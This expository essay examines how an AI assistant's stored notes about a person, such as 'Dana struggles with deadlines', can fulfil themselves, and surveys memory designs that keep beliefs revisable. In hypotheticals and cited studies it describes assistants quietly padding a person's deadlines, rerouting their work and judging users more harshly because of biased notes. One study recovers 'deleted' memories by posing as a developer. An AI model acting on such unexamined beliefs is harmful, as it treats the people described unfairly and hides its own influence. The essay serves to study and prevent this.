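Doctors sometimes use models that estimate whether a seriously ill patient will die. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a poor prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Suppose treatment would save 20 of 100 patients with a poor prognosis, and doctors withdraw it from all 100. The records will show 100 correct predictions, although 20 would have been wrong if the doctors had continued treatment. Withdrawing treatment can be right for a patient it can't help, but the records don't show which patients those were.

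Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that estimate which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. A high-risk prediction prompts extra follow-up care, which may keep the patient well. Such a prediction is self-negating because acting on it makes it less likely to come true. Each patient it helps then looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that judged both models by accuracy alone could therefore prefer the one whose predictions lead to deaths.

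### Do teachers' expectations change their pupils?

A patient can fulfil a prognosis without knowing about it or responding to it. Psychologists have also studied whether people perform better or worse because somebody expects them to, and much of their evidence comes from schools. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were likely to make unusual progress. They had chosen the pupils at random, so any later advantage had to come from the teachers' expectations or from chance. The researchers reported that the chosen pupils' IQ scores rose more than their classmates'.

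The evidence from Rosenthal's Pygmalion experiment is weak. According to Lee Jussim's chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, the result depended on some bizarre outlying IQ scores. Critics think teachers' expectations have no effect on IQ, and even advocates never consistently found correlations much above 0.2. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) recounts that Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no benefit.

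Other studies followed expectations that teachers formed on their own. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2019) covers every such study with numerical results that Jussim could find. The effects ranged from 0 to 0.4 on a correlation scale, and most were between 0.1 and 0.2. The simple average was 0.17, but weighting by sample size reduced it to 0.07. Larger studies found much smaller effects, probably because small studies that find nothing are seldom published.

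Suppose we split pupils into equal halves by their teachers' expectations, and again by their later achievement. If expectations had no effect, 50 percent of the high-expectation half would land in the high-achieving half. A correlation of 0.17 would raise that to 58.5 percent, and one of 0.07 to 53.5 percent.

Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 35 years of research. Self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are typically small, and teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. It remained unclear whether the effects do more harm than good. The effects may, however, be powerful among pupils from stigmatized groups. Far fewer studies have examined this, but Jussim reports unusually large effects among pupils who faced stigma because of race,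 class or low achievement.

The effects also seem to fade. Jussim, in *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, found four studies that followed classroom effects over time. None found that the effects accumulated, and all found at least some sign that they weakened.

This research makes it unlikely that a single wrong note would transform Dana's work. It is less reassuring about long-term effects, because pupils often get a new teacher each year who can form a fresh opinion, while an assistant's note about Dana can stay in place for years.

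### A telephone call and a checkout

An experiment from 1977 shows how one person's expectation can change another person's behaviour to match it. Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid had pairs of students who had never met, a man and a woman, talk by telephone. Each man received a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman and was led to believe that she was the person he was talking to. The women didn't know about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's side of the recordings rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when the men had seen an attractive photograph. The men had also been warmer in those conversations, and the women probably responded in kind. Each pair had only one short conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that such changes last.

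In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) looked for a similar effect in ordinary work. They followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, and a computer set their shifts without regard to their preferences, so the researchers could compare each cashier's work across managers. They classified cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, 28 percent of the total, as minority workers.

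Managers took an implicit association test, in which they sorted names and words as quickly as possible. Managers received a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent". The table compares how outcomes changed for minority cashiers and for other cashiers when a manager's score was one standard deviation higher, and each figure is the difference between the two changes.

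| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked | Close to schedule | −3.3 minutes per shift |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

Apart from absence, these changes are small, but most managers were biased, with an average score 1.35 standard deviations from neutral. Overall, minority and other cashiers performed about equally well, but with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9 percent more customers than the others. A company that compared only the overall averages would not see that the managers' behaviour was hiding this advantage.

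The researchers later surveyed the cashiers about what the managers had done, and half of those they tried to contact responded. The responses showed little sign of hostility. Minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them, and these managers gave them fewer cleaning jobs than other managers did. But minority cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers, which Glover and colleagues interpret as a sign of less contact. Cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered, so on this account, neglect alone can make somebody's work worse. An assistant that rarely sent Dana questions or urgent jobs might have a similar effect, even if none of its messages were unkind.

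The computer-made schedules make this stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of biased and unbiased managers. But managers took the test about 17 months after the study period, so bad experiences with minority cashiers could have made some of them biased, although the researchers think this unlikely. The test also measures bias imprecisely, so the real effects may be larger than those in the table.

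### When people accept the label

The women on the telephone never saw the photographs, and the cashiers did not see their managers' test scores. But an assistant may reveal its beliefs about a person to that person, by stating them or through what it offers. Experiments on online advertising suggest that even an indirect hint can change how people see themselves.

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of advertisements that people believed were based on their own online behaviour. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of them, with 188 students. After ten minutes of browsing, the students all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing,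 told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to think that the advertisement implied sophisticated taste in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

In another experiment, people who believed that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product was based on their behaviour came to think of themselves as more environmentally conscious and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The label thus affected behaviour unrelated to the product.

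According to Summers and colleagues, however, the label had an effect only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. Dana, who has been late three times in twelve reports, might accept the label "struggles with deadlines", while somebody who had never been late would probably dismiss it. If labels at work have a similar effect, half-true ones are the most likely to change people. But "sophisticated" and "green" are flattering labels, and people may resist unflattering ones more.

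#### Workers read their AI-written profiles

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) showed 20 employees of one large organization what a language model had inferred about them. The employees supplied 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. OpenAI's o1 model searched these for evidence of 23 communication habits, such as talkativeness and worry, and rated each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements. The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then compared the scores and read the conversations the model had used as evidence.

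The model's rating differed from the employee's by 1.39 points on average. The researchers classified the employees' responses in 411 reviews, each covering one habit:

| Response | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The employee agreed with the model | 141 |
| The employee rejected the model's score | 142 |
| The employee chose a score in between | 42 |
| The employee adopted the model's score | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

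Employees changed their self-ratings in 73 reviews, about a third of the 215 in which they disagreed with the model and reached a clear decision. Shang and colleagues call the counts approximate, and their paper reports 42 compromises in one place and 99 in another.

Some of these changes look like learning. After reading the examples, one employee decided that they had underestimated how much they talked. The model's belief was already true, so this would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In other cases, the model had mistaken the demands of a job for personality. One employee led conversations because the job required it, and another sounded worried because a project manager has to look for risks.

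A worker who accepted a mistaken score and began to behave as it described would make the profile true. Shang and colleagues can't say whether this happens, because their study consisted of a single two-hour session per person and did not measure later behaviour. The model also overrated socially desirable traits, so some of the scores may have been pleasant to accept, whereas Dana would probably find "unreliable" harder to accept than "precise".

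### How the note about Dana could come true

Suppose the assistant acts on its note by telling Dana that reports are due on Wednesday when the client needs them on Friday. After a few weeks, Dana notices that Thursday reports cause no trouble and starts using the extra day. Each Thursday report counts as late in the log, which uses the stated deadline. By that standard the note has come true, although Dana is responding sensibly to a padded deadline.

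Reminders can preserve the belief that Dana is unreliable even when they work. With the invented figures used earlier, unreliable people are on time with 70 percent of reports and reliable people with 90 percent, so five punctual reports outweigh one late one. If a reminder raises these figures to 94 and 96 percent, a punctual report barely distinguishes the two kinds of people, and it takes 53 punctual reports to outweigh the same late one. The reminders may be good for Dana's work, but they remove most of the evidence that could show Dana doesn't need them. An assistant that ignored the effect of its reminders would give Dana too much credit for punctual reports.

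Researchers have tested parts of this chain with AI agents, but not always with agents that had a persistent memory:

| Link | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes an overly broad note | Yes, with persistent memory, but about users and procedures rather than colleagues | Not needed |
| The note changes what the agent does | Yes, with persistent memory, including harsher judgements of a user's work | Not needed |
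| The agent's choices limit or distort what it learns about people | Yes, in simulated hiring, with the full history in view instead of stored notes | The policing model by Ensign and colleagues |
| The agent saves its own mistakes and copies them later | Yes, with persistent memory, but in tasks such as driving, not in beliefs about people | Not needed |
| People work differently because of how they are treated | None | Classrooms, the telephone experiment and the cashiers of Glover and colleagues |
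| People come to see themselves as the agent describes them | Changed self-ratings in one session, in the study by Shang and colleagues | Advertising experiments |

None of these studies followed one belief all the way from an assistant's note to a person's changed work and back into the assistant's memory. The most important untested step is whether the way an assistant treats people changes their work. An assistant may affect people less than a manager does, because they may care less about its opinion, or it may affect them more if it assigns their work and sets their deadlines every day.

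An experiment could borrow the 1968 classroom design. Researchers would choose some employees at random, add a note about each one to the memory of that employee's assistant, and compare everyone's work several months later. Random choice would separate the effect of the note from any truth in it. An unfavourable note could harm the employees, so the researchers might have to follow Rosenthal and Jacobson and use only favourable ones, such as "Dana is excellent with deadlines". The experiment would then not show whether a note such as "Dana struggles with deadlines" can make itself come true.

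## How can a memory system keep its derived beliefs open to revision?

Deleting the note "Dana struggles with deadlines" may not remove the belief. The log still shows weeks of urgent reports going to a colleague, and a model that reads it may again conclude that Dana can't handle them.

A belief is revisable if an agent can trace it to its evidence, test it, weaken it and withdraw it. Researchers have tried several ways to make beliefs revisable, and the simplest is to store no conclusions.

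### Keep the episodes and discard the conclusions

A mistaken rule can return after it is deleted from memory, when a model infers it again from logs of what the agent did while following it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is suggestive at best. The researchers flagged a stored rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then traced newer rules back to the rules the agent was using when it produced the logs behind them. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because any rule that an agent uses mainly on hard tasks will look harmful. The researchers also lack the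 group sizes and did not recheck these totals.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores logs of past tasks and their outcomes. It handles each new task in four steps:

1. Software finds up to ten similar past tasks and compares how well different ways of using past experience worked on them.
2. It picks one of four options: show the agent old logs unchanged, extract useful actions from successes, derive a plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures.
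3. It retrieves about five suitable logs. Unless the agent is to see them unchanged, a model turns them into guidance for this task.
4. The agent does the task. The software saves the new log and outcome and discards the guidance.

The choice in the second step is a bandit problem like the ones in the hiring experiments. Each option gets a score:

score = average past reward + 0.5 · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number of those that used the option. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. A success earns 1 point, minus 0.05 if it took an extra call to write guidance. The second term favours options with little history, so the software keeps trying them.

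Wang and colleagues ran three open-weight models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they tested each model on tasks it had not seen.

| What the agent stored | Average success | Average model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, with guidance written for each task and discarded | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Logs only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Logs and rules | 49.3% | 9.5 |
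| Rules only | 49.0% | 10.2 |

The difference in calls is tiny, and counting calls ignores how much text each one contains. The difference in success is more convincing, especially because the researchers also tested a version that wrote the same kind of guidance but kept it for later tasks. Keeping the guidance cut Llama 4 Scout's success on household chores from 54.7 to 26.7 percent, but cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0 to 92.7 percent.

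Checking rules before storing them was only a partial substitute for Anti-Persistence. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for the shopping tasks, the success rate of a rules-only memory rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, still below the 56.0 percent that Anti-Persistence reached without those rules. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate to 44.0 percent. The researchers don't report how much these results varied between runs.

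Other designs beat Anti-Persistence in two of the nine combinations of model and setting, both with Gemma 4 31B. Reflexion, an older method that stores an agent's written reflections on its attempts, reached 98.0 percent on household chores, against 97.3 for Anti-Persistence. Storing both logs and rules reached 56.3 percent on science tasks, against 54.1. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. But the benefit of Anti-Persistence may shrink as models improve. Gemma, which scored highest of the three models when none had memory, gained only about 3 points on average over plain logs, while the other two gained about 8.

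An office assistant built this way would store Dana's twelve reports and form a judgement only when someone asked who should write Friday's report. This agrees with the puzzle experiments, in which the model did better with original solutions than with lessons it kept rewriting. The log would still be a problem, because old guidance can still have an influence through the behaviour it shaped, as Wang and colleagues accept. The assistant would at least have to mark its reminders and reassignments as its own actions.

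### Keep rival explanations

In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If it stores "API X failed" and stops trying, it never learns that the service was only limiting traffic for a while. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and shows the agent both.

A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Supporting evidence raises it by a rule called noisy-OR, with a ceiling of 0.99:

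new score = 1 − (1 − old score) · (1 − strength of the new evidence)

If new evidence supports a different conclusion about the same thing, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25. The software keeps the earlier score as history.

Applied to Dana's record, this rule overcounts related evidence and gives far too much weight to the latest report. Suppose "Dana is unreliable" enters at 0.7 after the first late report, and a model rates each further late report as evidence of strength 0.7. The score rises to 0.91 and then to 0.973, because the formula treats three delays with one cause as three independent pieces of evidence. If the model then reads a punctual report as "Dana is reliable", the score falls to 0.25 in a single step, and one more late report lifts it to 0.775. Liao and colleagues describe these numbers as a model's confidence scores, not as calibrated probabilities.

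The system still completed 59 percent of household tasks, compared with 54 percent for the next-best memory system and 22 percent without memory. It also had the best average on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.4 on LoCoMo for word overlap with the right answers, compared with a published score of 41.0 for Mem0.

Keeping the alternative conclusions helped most. Success on household tasks was 59.9 percent with half the stored examples, which worked slightly better than using all of them. It fell to 28.7 percent when the memory kept only the likeliest conclusion, but only to 51.8 percent when it kept every conclusion and hid the scores. In Dana's file, having "delayed by a family illness in March" next to "struggles with deadlines" may therefore matter more than the scores attached to them.

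Liao and colleagues also tested 102 cases in which a badly wrong conclusion ranked high in the memory and the right one was missing. They then made ten updates, each randomly accurate or misleading. BeliefMem moved the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored a single conclusion. Answering questions took fewer tokens with BeliefMem than with the main competing systems, but writing and merging took more than in an ordinary memory.

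### Record what each belief rests on

An assistant has to keep some conclusions, because it can't work out a quarter's schedule again every time somebody mentions it. If it also stores the reasons for each conclusion, it can at least find out when those reasons no longer hold.

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a way to keep derived beliefs open to revision. Each belief has one or more justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that the program must hold, and it can also list beliefs that the program must not hold. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications is satisfied. Otherwise it is "out", which means unsupported rather than false.

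"Dana is unreliable" could have this justification: the program holds that three reports were late in March, and it does not hold that the delays had an outside cause. A plan to give urgent reports to a colleague rests in turn on "Dana is unreliable". Then the news of the illness arrives:

1. Someone mentions the illness, and the assistant logs it as an outside cause of the delays.
2. The justification required that no such cause be known, so it fails. "Dana is unreliable" has no other justification and goes out.
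3. The plan has now lost its support. The program flags it, and somebody can decide whether urgent reports should go to Dana again.
4. All twelve reports stay in the record, including the three late ones.

Johan de Kleer's later version (1986) labelled beliefs with the assumptions they depend on. A program could then hold one set of conclusions that assumed the delays had an outside cause and another that assumed they didn't. Both systems were built for formal statements with explicit links, so using them on ordinary office messages requires a person or a program to work out the links.

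#### Cascades through an agent's memory

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt truth maintenance to language-model agents. A model compares new evidence with the stored records and decides whether it updates or contradicts any of them. Fixed rules then follow the links:

| Label | Which records get it | Change in retrieval score for questions about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Records the change doesn't reach | +0.12 |
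| Needs verification | Claims that the replaced record supported | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Decisions that used those claims | −0.10 |
| Superseded | The record that new evidence replaced | −0.22 |

The software deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. Before answering, a model also checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

The news about Dana might not start this cascade, because only an update or a contradiction does. The illness contradicts none of the three log entries, since the reports were late. A model would probably classify the message as a refinement and leave "Dana is unreliable" active. For the cascade to start, the assistant would have needed a separate record, "The March delays had no outside cause", which the message could replace. People rarely write down what they take for granted, and there is little reason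 to expect a model summarizing a log to do so unprompted.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases with three questions each. It answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, while the best competing system answered 271. A system that rewrote old records in place correctly answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the answers.

The cascade contributed little to this result. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions raised errors on the relevant questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. Cascades might matter more in a larger memory, since each case had only six old records and the new evidence usually reached the model anyway.

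The more serious limit is that annotators supplied the links showing which records depend on which. The results show what software can do with correct links, but nobody has those for an office log. Every record downstream of a change in these cases was also out of date, so the test couldn't detect a system that withdraws too much. PACMI made 400 extra model calls over the benchmark, mostly because it checked every question, while each rival that used extra calls made 100.

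#### Writing the links at the right moment

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe Tether, a system in which a model itself writes the links between conclusions and their reasons. An agent usually reaches a conclusion in the same conversation as the reasons for it, but if one of those reasons later fails, that usually comes up in a different conversation. In one of their simulated histories, an assistant confirms that a software library passes a verification check that relies on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library, but neither the request nor the stored verdict mentions the key.

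Tether saves each verdict with links to its support. Whenever the agent looks up a verdict, software follows those links through the whole store. If any support has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can verify it again.

Of 1,364 items whose problem lay in something they depended on, an agent with Tether published 4, while an agent with the same kind of memory but no links published 844. The Tether agent also made 37 percent fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything. Treating every verdict as unsettled after any failure was about as safe, but took 32 percent more checks than Tether.

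These figures apply when the user states the dependency in the conversation where the agent reaches its verdict. In a smaller test, the user stated it in a separate session. Tether then published 9 percent of the affected items if the statement came before the verdict, and 22 percent if it came after. Almost all of these mistakes involved a missing link in the chain. Tether published 40 of the 81 items with a missing link, compared with 1 of the 370 with a complete chain. When a weaker model wrote the memory, Tether published 30 percent of affected items even if the user stated the dependency in the same conversation as the verdict.

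Dana's case resembles the harder version. The assistant may write its note at the end of March and hear about the illness in April, in a conversation about holiday dates. It also has no tool that can verify whether Dana is reliable, the way one can check a library, so an "unsettled" label can only send it back to the reports. Even that depends on the model acting on the label, and models often mishandle conclusions whose support has been withdrawn.

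Links also help when a belief needs repair. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, note that a pointer can make evidence easier to recover even if the pointer itself contains no information about the answer. They also warn that fixing a memory for one purpose can spoil it for another. In their example, an audit receipt turns out to be invalid, and resetting the whole plan would repeat work on a project that the receipt never affected. Wiping everything the assistant knows about Dana would similarly remove the punctual reports along with the unfair note.

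### Detecting a change and getting the new answer right

A belief can become outdated without being contradicted. If the rule is "late at least three times in the past six months", it stops describing Dana in October because March is more than six months ago.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, tested beliefs of this kind. They generated twelve months of email, chats, calendar entries and other records for simulated people. From these, a model derived 48 items per person, six of which depended on the person's own definitions. "Important contacts", for example, meant anybody with at least a set number of one-off meetings within a set number of days. After a change, the share of affected items that the memory gets right is

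(1 − m) · r + m · a

Here m is the share of changes the software misses, r is the share of re-derived beliefs that are correct, and a is the share of beliefs it didn't re-derive that are correct.

With invented values of m = 0.3, r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the result is 17 percent. Detecting every change would raise it only to 20 percent, while increasing r to 0.95 with the same detection would raise it to about 70 percent.

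After a definition changed, Xu and colleagues measured how much Qwen3.5-9B benefited from software that detected nearly every change. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points when the model worked out the new value by reading records, by 25.4 points when a program it wrote calculated the value, and by 26.9 points with an exact calculation. None of four open-weight models correctly re-derived more than a quarter of the changed items that depended on definitions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly re-derived 92 percent when given every relevant record and 50 percent when given a selection, but reading every record took up to 44,000 tokens per belief.

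This is a reason for Dana to have a small program count the reports and to use the model only to explain the result. Programs can also be wrong, though, and Qwen's often returned a value for a record that had been deleted.

Links to evidence also failed to detect every change. Software that watched only the groups of records the model had cited missed 17 percent of changed items after edits to records and 32 percent after changes to definitions. Most of the missed changes came from records that became relevant later. Likewise, a belief linked to Dana's twelve reports would not be flagged when the thirteenth arrived. Watching whole sources, such as the entire calendar, caught almost every change, but it also meant re-deriving more than 99 percent of the items that had not changed.

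### When nothing announces the change

All these cascades start when something new enters the memory. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, look at changes that never enter it. Their agent remembers which account belongs to a friend's phone number. The number passes to someone else in the contacts database, nobody tells the agent, and its next payment goes to a stranger.

Their remedy is a derivation certificate. The agent saves a conclusion along with a few read-only checks, such as looking up which contact has a given number, and the values those checks returned. Software repeats the checks before the agent reuses the conclusion. If the values match, the agent can reuse it. Otherwise, it solves the task again.

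| Memory | Success when nothing changed | Success after a silent change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 69% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83% | 18% |
| Derivation certificates | 81% | 71% |

These rates cover 700 tasks for which the researchers had largely written the checks by hand. In 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, the agent acted on the wrong target after a silent change 143 times with ordinary retrieval and once with certificates. Each successful task also cost 26 percent less with certificates than with no memory. On unfamiliar tasks, where a model wrote the checks, the agent with certificates succeeded about as often as it did without memory, at a 23 percent lower cost.

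Whether a check pays depends on how often the old answer still holds. Ren and Zhang express this as

cost of checking < chance the answer is still valid × (cost of solving − cost of reusing)

If an answer is still valid 80 percent of the time, and solving takes 10 calls while reusing takes 1, then a check is worthwhile if it takes up to 7.2 calls. In one simulation, answers that rested on many facts took as much work to check as to solve again. The same is true of a trait belief, because checking whether Dana is usually punctual means going through all the reports. Certificates work better for narrower facts, such as which team Dana is on. They also need a source to query, and no database can tell the assistant whether Dana's relative has recovered.

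### Separate traits, states and episodes

A memory system can store episodes, states and traits as different kinds of record, because they should not all last equally long. An episode, such as "a report arrived two days late on 6 March", is permanent. A state, such as "Dana is dealing with an illness in the family", has an expected end. A trait, such as "Dana is unreliable", needs evidence from several separate periods. PGMem and QUMem are loosely related designs in which the agent infers a person's present state when a question comes up instead of relying on an old profile.

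Suppose Dana delivers 90 percent of reports on time in an ordinary month and 20 percent during a family crisis (both figures are invented). In early April, the assistant thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the crisis is continuing, so the chance that Friday's report will be on time is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 20, or about 73 percent. A message that the relative is home might lower the chance of a continuing crisis to 5 percent, which would raise the forecast to about 87 percent without changing the assistant's view of what Dana is generally like.

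The difficult part is recognizing what the message means for the reports. Models did this poorly when an event only implied a change in someone's preferences. The system can also misclassify a late report at the start, because a single one doesn't show whether the cause is a bad month or a habit. Recording the lateness as a state with an end date is safer, because a mistaken entry then expires instead of persisting as a trait.

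### What a revisable record could contain

None of these systems stores everything that Dana's case calls for. A fuller record, written at the end of June after six more punctual reports, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dana delivers about 30 percent of reports late, not about 10 percent |
| Scope | Written reports for this office; nothing about meetings, confidences or promises to clients |
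| Evidence for | Three late reports in March, with links; count as one event |
| Evidence against | Fifteen punctual reports, with links |
| Assumption | The March delays had one outside cause, which has ended |
| Assistant's own influence | Reminders before each of the last six reports |
| Confidence | 22 percent |
| Used by | Extra reminders; sending urgent work to a colleague |
| Review | 30 September, or after a late report, a new explanation or a change of job |

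The claim uses the same invented rates as before. If the odds start even, one late event and fifteen ordinary punctual reports would leave a 6 percent chance that Dana is unreliable. The reminders weaken the last six reports as evidence, so the chance is 22 percent.

The exact percentage isn't very reliable, because nobody knows the true rates in this office. Writing down the inputs is still useful, because a manager who thinks the illness explains less than the recorded estimate can change that one line and have a program recalculate. The fields also apply to any belief about a person, whereas the fairness tags described earlier depended on an auditor finding bias in the note's wording.

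The "used by" line lists what the assistant must undo if the claim fails. The review date prompts a check even if no new evidence does. Neither produces new evidence, though. If all urgent work goes to a colleague, the assistant will find no urgent reports by Dana at the September review. It would have to assign Dana some urgent work, for the same reason that a bonus for variety helped in the hiring game.

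Such a record takes far more work to maintain than a sentence, and most beliefs don't justify that work. A note that Dana prefers PDF files, for example, doesn't need a review date. The record makes sense for beliefs that affect how the assistant treats somebody.

### Which methods have researchers tried on people?

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a definite right answer:

| Method | What the tests involved | Beliefs about people? |
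|---|---|---|
| Anti-Persistence | Chores, shopping and science tasks | No |
| BeliefMem | Household tasks and long conversations | Personal facts in the conversations |
| PACMI | 100 invented cases in five subject areas | 20 cases about personal profiles, such as a change of profession |
| MemShift | Simulated people's records | Yes, including close friends and important contacts |
| Tether | Software, research and manufacturing | No |
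| Derivation certificates | Tasks in simulated apps | Contact details, but no judgements |

MemShift comes closest to Dana's case because its items summarize many events under a definition. But unlike "unreliable", which has no agreed rule, "important contact" was defined by an exact rule, so a program could calculate the right answer. None of these tests measured whether a method makes an agent withdraw an unfair judgement of somebody's character or treat that person differently afterwards.

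### The price of keeping the evidence

All of these methods store more than the conclusion, and several need the original episodes. Some of those episodes are private, such as the illness of Dana's relative, who may never have used the assistant.

Deleting a sensitive episode doesn't necessarily remove what the agent learned from it. In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues report that every stored derived memory they measured still leaked information after a simulated person revoked consent. A system that links beliefs to their source records could at least find the beliefs that came from the deleted record.

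Deletion can also bring back the unfair belief. In Doyle's scheme, "Dana is unreliable" went out because the program had a record of an outside cause for the delays. If somebody erases the record of the illness for privacy, no outside cause remains on record, the old justification is satisfied again, and the belief comes back in. The assistant could avoid this by replacing the episode with a shorter entry, such as "three delays in March, one outside cause, ended in April; details removed". That entry protects the relative's privacy and keeps the correction, but a later reader has to take the explanation on trust.

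## What can the person described see, correct and delete?

A memory system can check its beliefs only against what somebody has recorded, and the assistant can't work out from its log that Dana's relative was ill in March and has since recovered. Dana could explain this in one sentence, but doesn't know that the note "Dana struggles with deadlines" exists.

The manager who uses the assistant can open a settings page and read some of what it has stored. Dana may not have an account, and even if Dana has one, its settings page wouldn't show the manager's notes.

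### What users can open and edit

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their memory controls on help pages, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A summary or a list of saved memories, depending on the version | A list of topics | A summary |
| Is it complete? | No | Yes, according to Anthropic | Google describes it as what Gemini "understands" about the user |
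| How users correct it | Type a correction, or highlight the text that is wrong | Edit a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Edit the summary, or type an instruction |
| What happens when they delete a chat | A memory saved from it may remain | Memories from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. The sources listed under an answer may also be incomplete. A user might therefore notice that ChatGPT treats them as disorganized but be unable to find the belief responsible. The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original source.

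Claude's list of topics covers its whole memory, but on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, so someone who deletes a topic may have to delete the conversation too.

Gemini's summary is the newest of the three. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that it was officially available to US adults with a paid plan, but also worked on a free account elsewhere. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, told Gemini to remove the fact that Ellis had two cats. Afterward, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats. That trace is harmless, but a similar trace of a deleted note about deadlines would reveal the note's subject.

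### Deleting the chat but keeping the note

According to Anthropic, Claude's older memory, a summary rewritten every day, dropped material from deleted conversations. The current version stores separate entries that remain after the chats they came from are deleted, and users have to delete those entries themselves. Companies that set their own retention period can have old entries expire automatically.

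Deleting only the note can also fail. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app, such as Gmail, to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find the information in either place.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much survives when a system deletes an original record but keeps the summary made from it. They hid random codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in users' past conversations and asked the memory system to forget them. They then tried to get the codes from the agent by asking directly, asking what it recalled about the user, and posing as a developer. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes they recovered, measured separately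 for original records and summaries. The table gives the higher of the two scores.

| What the agent kept | What the system deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Nothing | 79% | 70% |
| Original messages | The code in the messages | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts | Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Key facts | The code in the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Key facts | The code in messages and summaries | 0% | 0% |

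When the agent worked from a summary of key facts, deleting the code from the original messages made no measurable difference. Three ways of cleaning the summary worked equally well: rewriting it from the cleaned messages, removing the code and anything left empty, and replacing the code with a redaction mark.

The deletion test covered only 50 cases, so it could have found zero failures even if the true failure rate were a few percent. It also used random codes, which are easier to delete than beliefs. Chen and colleagues looked for exact copies and acknowledge that this can't detect a paraphrase. A belief such as "Dana struggles with deadlines" contains none of the dates or messages behind it, so a search for the deleted text wouldn't find it.

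### Which inferences do people accept?

Few users ever see what a model could infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States inferences drawn from their own chats. The researchers' software extracted facts from each participant's exported chats, drew inferences from those facts, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants chose one inference from each of six categories, including personality, goals and relationships, and the software added the most sensitive remaining one in each. Participants rated 215 inferences in total, then sketched and explained who should be allowed to use them.

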